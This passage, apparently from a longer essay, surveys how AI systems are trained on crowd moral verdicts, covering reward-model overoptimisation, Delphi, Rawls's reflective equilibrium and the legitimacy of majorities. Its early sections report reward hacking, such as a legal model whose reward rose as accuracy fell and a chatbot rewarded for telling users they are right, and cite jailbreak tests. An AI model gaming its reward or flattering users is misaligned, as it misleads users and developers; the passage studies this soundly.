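A misjudged action does no harm unless the system picks it. Suppose ten of the 20 actions are acceptable and ten are wrong, and the wrong ones earn more reward, as cheating often does. If the system takes the highest-reward action that the classifier approves, it will do something wrong whenever the classifier approves at least one of the ten wrong actions, which happens 53% of the time. If it picked at random among the approved actions, it would do wrong about 7% of the time with the same classifier. If there were 100 wrong actions, the chance that the classifier approves at least one would exceed 99.9%.

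In practice, a classifier's mistakes are correlated, since one that misjudges a description of a theft will probably misjudge similar descriptions. This makes any given set of actions less likely to contain a mistake than if mistakes were independent, but a system that finds one mistake has also found many similar ones.

Scores on a scale have a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a reward model's score is an action's true value plus random noise, and the true value and the noise are normally distributed with the same spread. An action that scores 2 points above average then has an expected true value only 1 point above average, because high-scoring actions tend to be ones whose noise raised their score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that, with noise of this kind, optimisation improves the system more slowly than the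 scores rise but never makes it worse.

The system gets worse only if the errors favour some kind of bad behaviour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a reward model whose errors favour no behaviour, because it overrates every action by the same amount. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks actions perfectly, so choosing the action with the highest score does no harm.

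*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of a harmful error in a reward model. A system produces two ordinary outputs 49% of the time each and a strange one 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively, but the reward model wrongly gives the strange output the highest score. The reward looks informative on the system's usual outputs because it ranks the first ordinary output above the second, and the strange one rarely appears. Average acceptability starts at 0.74 but would fall to 0.4 if the system always produced the highest-scoring output.

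When a panel of five happens to get the majority view wrong, the error is mostly noise and shouldn't favour any particular behaviour. Errors that depend on wording are more dangerous. Delphi sometimes misjudged a terrible act when the query gave it a good purpose, as with genocide that creates jobs. An agent that describes its own plans could learn to add such purposes. Similarly, if a reward model favours whoever tells the story, a chatbot can get a higher reward by telling users that they are in the right. Datasets that leave out contested cases add another risk, because nothing in the training data corrects the reward model's scores on those cases.

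### Measured overoptimisation

Overoptimisation occurs when a system's reward keeps rising while its real performance stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues measured it on chatbot replies. Having people judge every reply would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised replies against the small models and checked them with the large one.

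The large model's score first rose and then fell. In one method, known as best-of-n, the system writes n replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. The true gain followed the formula

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here d measures how far the chosen replies have moved from the system's original ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to results for up to 1,000 replies, then confirmed it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance.

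*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar overoptimisation curve with newer methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers can slow overoptimisation by retraining the reward model on new human feedback, but each round helps less than the one before.

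More votes help too, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K limits how far the system may move from its original behaviour. If the gain were exactly proportional to this, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. The formula also tells developers to relax the limit K only in step with log M, because moving further risks overoptimisation. The slow growth persisted when the researchers added random noise that reversed about a third of the labels. A bias that all the voters share would be a different matter, and they didn't test one.

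These experiments use a model as the standard of truth. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose answers could be marked right or wrong. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, its reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while its accuracy on 84 held-out cases fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 cases had dropped by 43 percentage points. The answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon, so they looked more like a lawyer's work.

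*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, comes closest to testing this on moral judgement. The researchers took 156 dilemmas from classic novels such as *Les Misérables*. A small language model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of a given ethical theory, compared them in pairs, and was rewarded for those it judged best. The researchers then tested the model on other material.

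| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party is narrating | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Training made the model sound more decisive but did not make it a better judge. The reward favoured words like "must" and "should" more than any other feature of style the researchers measured, and the model used them more after training. Its accuracy as a judge would not have revealed this change. On pairs of arguments that it could decide both before and after training, it picked the one people had rated higher 82.4% of the time before and 82.2% after. But the share of pairs it couldn't decide rose from 33.5% to 47.3%.

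This experiment rewarded the quality of an argument rather than agreement with a majority. None of these experiments optimised a system against verdicts from a moral survey and then asked new people about the actions it chose, so the size of the effect for majority verdicts is unknown.

### Rewards that keep the disagreement

A reward model can predict how people will divide over each option instead of giving it a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to give each option a range of scores, which should be wide when people disagree about the option. Raters had judged some of the chatbot replies in their dataset on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, but the models' training data did not include which criterion was used. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful reply from a chatbot.

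| Reward model | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from pessimism. Predicting a range did not help until the researchers scored each reply by the low end of it.

A moral agent with a pessimistic reward would avoid divisive actions whenever a less divisive one was available. But a driverless-car dilemma may have no such option. The agent might then choose an action that 60% of people mildly oppose over one that 40% strongly oppose, which contradicts the majority verdict.

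A developer could also reward a model for matching the split in opinion, which is what Russo and colleagues measured. That would suit a chatbot that tells people what others think. But an agent has to act, and if it matched a 55–45 split, it would act on the minority view 45% of the time.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting each survey respondent's answer separately. The developer decides the makeup of a jury, for example six men and six women, and the system draws matching respondents, predicts their answers and combines them into a verdict. It can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the verdict, which helps show how contested a case is.

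Gordon and colleagues tested this on toxic online comments. When 18 moderators of online communities chose their own juries, the juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the dataset would have supplied, and 14% of the classifications changed. The system also predicted the ordinary combined label more accurately than a standard classifier did, with an average error of 0.27 instead of 0.41.

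Individuals' answers to moral dilemmas may be harder to predict. The small language models that Kumar and Jurgens tested could not predict individuals' moral choices significantly better than chance. Jury learning also requires a record of who gave each answer, and preferably many answers from each person. The Moral Machine has about 14 answers per voter, and most items in the Commonsense Norm Bank come from one worker's rule.

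Another approach is to drop the vote and train on a stated moral theory. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 decide which of two actions utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics would each favour. They kept 171 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed and trained a separate small model for each theory. Each model earned 3 points for choosing the action that fitted its theory and lost 1 point for choosing the other. It could earn up to 2 more points for using the theory's vocabulary, so a wrong choice could still score as much as 1 point.

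An and Du tested the models on 50 unseen dilemmas. Their alignment score compares how well a model's choices fit each of three theories. The three scores add up to 1, but they aren't the percentages of choices that fit each theory.

| Theory | Before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Duty-based | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | No improvement |

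The 50 test dilemmas come from the same dataset as the training dilemmas, so this is a held-out test, although An and Du call it out-of-distribution generalisation. They also picked the best point in training using the test results, which inflates the scores. The duty-based model's scores peaked halfway through training and then declined.

Training on a moral theory avoids having to choose which majority to follow, but somebody still has to choose the theory. The labels here also come from one language model's assessment of what each theory implies, and a system trained on them can learn to exploit that model's mistakes just as it could exploit a survey's.

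### What the laboratories use

Leading AI companies have mostly asked the public about general principles, not individual dilemmas. In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic turned the popular rules into a written constitution and trained a model on it. In this method, a language model compares pairs of replies against the written principles, and its choices train the reward model. The Bradley–Terry step can stay the same, but the comparisons depend on how the language model interprets the principles people voted for.

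OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's published Model Spec its formal framework for how its models should behave. OpenAI first ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the Spec. They largely agreed with it, and OpenAI changed some of the rules in response to the disagreements. Survey answers can therefore affect a model's training only after OpenAI's staff have decided whether and how to rewrite a rule.

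A model trained on principles still has to work out what they imply for a new dilemma. People may reject what their own principles imply in a particular case, as many seem to do with age in driverless-car crashes. A model trained on a survey about principles could therefore do the opposite of one trained on a survey about dilemmas.

None of this shows that verdicts from surveys like ETHICS or the Moral Machine are used directly as a reward in training any current flagship model. They could still be used this way, because a document about how a model should behave doesn't list every reward used to train it.

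## Which verdict should count when nobody has been asked about the case?

To test whether a model extrapolates correctly, researchers need a right answer to compare with its prediction. Three verdicts could serve as the right answer for a dilemma that nobody has judged. The survey verdict is the answer most people would give if surveyed today. The informed verdict is the answer most people would give after learning the relevant facts and discussing the case. The justified verdict is the answer with the best moral reasons behind it, regardless of what anybody would say.

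An invented case shows how these can differ. A man with dementia asks every evening for his wife, who died years ago. His care home could calm him with phone calls in which software imitates her voice. He would believe he was talking to her, and he never agreed to anything like this while he was well. May the home make the calls?

| | How to find it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey verdict | Ask a random sample | 65% say yes, because the calls comfort him |
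| Informed verdict | Let the sample hear from nurses, families and people with early dementia, and then discuss the case | 40% say yes, after learning that some residents realise the truth and panic |
| Justified verdict | Weigh the arguments | No, if this kind of deception requires his earlier consent; yes, if relieving his distress matters more |

A model that answers "yes" matches the survey verdict but not the informed one. Whether it matches the justified verdict depends on an argument about deception that a vote can't settle. The three verdicts often agree, as they do in condemning a nurse who hits the man. But on contested cases, two researchers who agree about everything a model does can still disagree about whether it extrapolates well, because they may judge it against different verdicts. Nearly all the tests of models described so far used survey verdicts.

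### Is there a majority to discover?

A survey may not be enough to establish the majority verdict on imitating a dead woman's voice. Most people have never thought about it, so they may form a view only when somebody asks them, and how they are asked may shape that view.

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that this happens often. In one experiment, people chose between two road-safety programmes. Programme X saved more lives but cost more for each life saved, and 67% chose it. Other groups saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally good. For example, someone who filled in a cost for X below its actual $55 million would presumably reject X at the actual cost. By this measure, only 4% favoured X.

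So two reasonable ways of asking about the same programmes produced large, opposite majorities. According to Slovic, people choosing between options tend to go by the most important feature, here the number of lives, because that is easy to do and to justify. Filling in a number makes them weigh lives against money. In the care-home case, a yes-or-no question might likewise get a different majority from a question about how many calm evenings would make up for one night of panic.

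Most experiments on such reversals used gambles, including some played at a Las Vegas casino. People often chose a safe bet over a risky one, then set a higher selling price on the risky one. Economists tried hard to explain the reversals away, but they persisted with larger stakes and clearer instructions. They disappeared only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Moral dilemmas rarely come with feedback, so there is less reason to expect people's answers to become consistent.

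This evidence may mean that people have no preference on an unfamiliar question until somebody asks, in which case there would be no prior majority to discover. In their edited book *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) describe people as sometimes building preferences on the spot from whatever cues are available. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) take a more moderate view in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, where they argue that people work out specific preferences from more basic values. A person might have no view on voice imitation but firm views on honesty and comfort, and a forecaster could try to predict how the person will combine them.

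*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence for this possibility. Participants decided how a country should end a war in 21 scenarios. Bombing civilians would make the enemy surrender sooner and save a larger number of soldiers, and participants could choose no bombing, full bombing or something in between. The scenarios varied the number of soldiers at risk and how many soldiers each civilian death would save.

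Many people chose compromises, and their answers satisfied a strict test of consistency from economics, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. Roughly, a person fails this test if one of their choices implies that A is better than B while others imply that B is better than A. Guzmán and colleagues nevertheless think that the mind constructs a new ranking of the options for each dilemma and then discards it. If so, a person can construct an answer on the spot and still follow a stable rule, and knowing that rule is enough to predict the answer.

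However, the 21 scenarios told the same story and asked the same question with different numbers. The answers to the road-safety problem also fit a pattern found across a variety of problems, in which people gave the most important feature more weight when choosing than when filling in numbers. A good model could learn both habits and predict both majorities, but we still wouldn't know which majority to follow.

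A survey verdict therefore depends on both the dilemma and how people are asked about it. Researchers who test extrapolation should specify in advance how they will ask, and preferably ask in several ways. If every reasonable method gives the same majority, as with saving more lives in driverless-car crashes, it makes sense to say that researchers have discovered something about people's views. When methods disagree, the choice of method partly determines the result. Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, makes a similar point about law, where officials often justify an action by citing public preferences.

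Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, whom Slovic quotes, recommend that designers of surveys about the environment help people construct their preferences carefully. They want designers to act less like archaeologists and more like "architects, working to build a defensible expression of value". Designers would take people through each consideration before asking for an overall answer, which brings the survey verdict closer to the informed one.

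### Does discussion move the majority?

A group's verdict can change after its members deliberate and discuss the case. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, 119 people judged a trolley dilemma intuitively, after deliberation and after a group discussion. The share giving the utilitarian answer, which favours saving more lives, fell from 52.9% to 43.7% and then to 37.0%. The initial majority of 63 people could easily be due to chance. The final count of 44 would be very unlikely if opinion were evenly split, so the group went from no clear majority to a clear one against the utilitarian answer.

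Discussion may not explain the whole change, because the same people answered each time, and participants in the sleep study mentioned earlier also became less accepting of sacrifices in a second session. The researchers note that their result contradicts earlier work in which deliberation did not reduce utilitarian judgements. Nobody can yet predict an informed verdict by shifting a survey verdict in a standard direction.

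The outcome may also depend on who is in the group. *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making* had groups of three discuss the trolley and footbridge dilemmas until they reached a unanimous decision, and found adolescents more utilitarian than adults. When a group has to be unanimous, somebody may just give in. Even without that pressure, people tend to move towards what they think is the majority opinion, according to research cited in *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups*.

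Researchers could separate persuasion from conformity by having many groups discuss the same dilemma and each member vote privately afterwards. If most groups moved towards the same verdict whatever their initial majority, good arguments would be a plausible explanation. If each group moved towards its own initial majority, there might be no single informed verdict to predict.

Being "informed" also means knowing the relevant facts, but these studies don't test whether learning more facts changes people's verdicts, because participants in a trolley dilemma are given all the facts. In the care-home case, learning how residents react to the calls might change more minds than any discussion.

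### Rawls's procedure and what Delphi took from it

Jiang and colleagues trace Delphi's design to the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 paper *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. On their reading, Rawls proposed showing many moral scenarios to many people and finding the patterns in their answers, which was impractical before crowdsourcing and large language models. They say they started from examples instead of principles because computers struggle to apply abstract rules when the rules conflict, and because learning from many people leaves less room for the researchers' own values.

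Rawls did want to start from people's judgements, but was selective about which ones. The procedure goes roughly as follows.

1. Find competent judges. They need only normal intelligence, but they must know the facts of the case, keep an open mind, watch for their own biases and be able to imagine other people's interests as if they were their own.
2. Keep only their considered judgements, which they make under conditions that favour getting the answer right.
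3. Look for principles that would lead any competent person to the same verdicts, case by case.
4. Test the principles. Competent people should accept them after open discussion, and the principles should help settle disputes, including new ones. When a principle conflicts with some of the judgements, people should sometimes find on reflection that the judgements were mistaken.

People often blame others for traits they could not have avoided. When told that this conflicts with a principle they accept, many withdraw the blame. They are using the principle to correct their judgement, even if a majority shared that judgement.

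The table compares some of the conditions for a considered judgement with the data used to train Delphi.

| Rawls's condition | Delphi's training data |
|---|---|
| The judge has nothing to gain or lose | Mostly met, since workers judged strangers |
| The judge has inquired carefully into the facts | Workers read short descriptions |
| Everyone concerned has had a chance to state their side | Reddit posts give the narrator's side |
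| The conflict is real, not hypothetical | Workers made up the short ETHICS cases; Reddit posts at least claim to be true |
| Competent judges at other times and places agree | Mostly unknown, since most items come from one worker's rule |

Rawls gives some support to relying on the crowd. He says that competence belongs to no race or class, and he expects individual biases to cancel out over many judges and cases. But his procedure also requires principles that a person could state in ordinary language and apply, and Delphi gives a verdict without any. In the care-home case, Rawls would apply principles drawn from familiar cases and then ask whether competent people accepted the result after discussing it. A verdict reached this way is much closer to an informed verdict than to a survey verdict.

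In later work, Rawls called the two-way adjustment of judgements and principles reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow version from a wide one. In the narrow version, a person finds principles that fit their existing judgements and changes only a few of those judgements. In the wide version, they also consider rival principles and the arguments for and against them, and may revise anything. On an unfamiliar subject, they may start with no judgements and can form new ones as they go.

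*The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares the narrow version to writing a grammar for the way somebody already speaks. The grammar covers sentences the person has never said, just as the principles cover cases the person has never considered. A model that predicts majority verdicts is meant to cover new cases in a similar way, though without stating the principles. It can't meet the wide version's requirements, because its training includes no information about which judgements the majority would keep after hearing a good argument against them.

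Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi covers only one side of reflective equilibrium. Their hybrid system, which adds explicit moral rules, is a first attempt at the other side. They present the two-way method as Rawls's later amendment, but his 1951 paper already allows principles to overturn judgements. Scholars also dispute how far Rawls meant to describe human psychology. *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* argues that his account was partly psychological, which would make Delphi's descriptive approach less of a departure from it. Yet the 1951 paper explicitly separates its procedure from a psychological or sociological study of moral judgements.

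Reflective equilibrium doesn't guarantee the justified verdict either. A person can be well informed, calm, impartial and confident, and still be badly wrong. Wide reflective equilibrium is also impossible to complete, since nobody can consider every principle and argument.

### A record of opinions and a moral authority

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to turning recorded judgements into verdicts at all. They doubt that any dataset can represent all moral situations. They also argue that a model trained on such judgements can't merely describe what people think, because an answer like "it's wrong" is also an instruction about how to behave.

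A developer could partly meet this objection by having the system forecast opinion, as in "About 65% of Americans would find these calls acceptable." People can accept that forecast and still refuse to make the calls. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi is not ready to give people authoritative moral guidance. But the distinction between a forecast and guidance is harder to maintain when a system acts on its own predictions, because it is then using the forecast as a reason to act.

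Talat and colleagues also reject the comparison with a famous contest in which visitors guessed the weight of an ox and their average came very close. They call averaging moral judgements a category error because nothing can check those judgements the way a scale can check the guesses. As an example of a majority view that should not count, they give prejudice against Roma people, which most of the population shares in some parts of Europe. A model trained on that majority's answers could predict them perfectly, but it would be repeating a prejudice.

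Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that predicting people's moral answers is not moral competence. They compare it to perfectly predicting how people answer mathematical questions. A system that did this would confidently repeat people's errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, so its accuracy wouldn't show that it could do mathematics. The analogy holds even if ethics, unlike mathematics, lacks provable answers, because a common answer can be badly reasoned even when no proof refutes it.

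Part of moral competence is noticing which facts matter. Kilov and colleagues had six language models and members of the public analyse published moral scenarios, and asked other people which analyses were better. Four of the models beat the public at identifying the morally relevant features. On 12 new scenarios that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones, three of the models did worse than the public. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better. But most moral surveys, like the published scenarios, are weak tests of this skill, because whoever writes a short dilemma has already decided which facts matter.

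### Would ethicists do better?

If lay majorities lack authority, one alternative is to ask people who study ethics for a living. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich point out that this would require philosophers' intuitions to differ from other people's and to be less influenced by irrelevant factors.

The evidence on the second requirement is discouraging. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) varied the order of moral scenarios and found that it affected professional philosophers' judgements about as much as those of two comparison groups. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This is a problem for reflective equilibrium, because principles can't be a reliable check on judgements if both depend on which case came first.

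A follow-up by Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, gave participants a trolley problem and a choice between responses to a disease, with the outcomes worded differently. Philosophers were no less susceptible to order and wording than other academics. Making participants wait and encouraging them to consider other versions of the scenario didn't reduce these effects. According to a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed these findings.

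These experiments measured how far answers shift, but not how good they are. Kilov and colleagues came closer to measuring quality by including professional philosophers in the test with new scenarios. The philosophers' analyses did no better than the public's. But the assessors were members of the public, who may not recognise a better analysis, and only nine philosophers contributed answers.

There is little reason to replace a lay majority with a majority of ethicists. Ethicists can offer arguments, which other people can examine and reject, but their quick verdicts have no such advantage over anyone else's.

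### When the majority should decide, and when it shouldn't

One defence of majorities is that large groups tend to be right. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of judging correctly and do so independently, the majority is correct about 98% of the time. But the defence fails when a shared prejudice makes each person more likely to be wrong than right, which is also when a majority could do the most harm. If each person's chance falls to 40%, the majority is correct only about 2% of the time, and adding more people lowers that further.

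A better defence of majority verdicts is that they treat people as having the same standing to decide, so even those who lose the vote can accept the result. This defence doesn't assume that the majority is right. People who have to live under the same rules disagree about morality, and somebody's view will prevail. If it isn't the majority's, it will be that of a smaller group, such as a company's staff or a panel of experts. That group would need to explain why its members' opinions count for more than everybody else's, and the experiments on ethicists make that harder to do.

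This is a strong argument for following votes, but a weaker one for following predicted votes. A hospital that can predict that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask. If the patient is unconscious, a good prediction may be the best anyone can do, and the same could be true when a self-driving car has half a second to act. When there is time to ask, relying on a prediction denies people the chance to think about the case, hear objections and change their minds. Talat and colleagues call the result "populism without democracy". They add that the crowdworkers have no control over the new verdicts a system derives from their answers, and that those affected have nobody to argue with. The people whose votes count should also be the people who will live with the rule, which is hardly the case when 137 American crowdworkers supply the votes for a chatbot used around the world.

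Even a real vote has limits. The democratic argument rests on everyone having equal standing, so it can't justify a vote that denies equal standing to some. A majority hostile to Roma people may decide many things, but not whether Roma people have rights. Rawls gives a different reason for limits, which is that restricting someone requires good evidence that they would otherwise harm others. The Inquisition claimed that heretics endangered other people's salvation, but it had no good evidence for this and still would have had none if everybody had agreed with it.

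Jiang and colleagues used such a limit to test Delphi, combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups to produce statements like "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, most often when the group was defined by wealth or class. For statements that people *should* have the right, the figure fell to 0.2%, so some of the disagreement may reflect how the world is rather than how people think it ought to be.

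Training on crowdworkers' corrections to Delphi's answers roughly halved both figures. In that version, the Declaration served only to measure the errors, and the corrections still came from a crowd. A limit meant to apply even when the majority opposes it can't depend on majority support, so developers would have to build it in separately and explain why they chose it.

In the care-home case, the public has a good claim to decide whether homes may offer imitated calls and what families must be told, but a much weaker claim to decide that this man may be deceived. If he had refused the calls while he was well, a 65% majority in favour would not be a good reason to make them.
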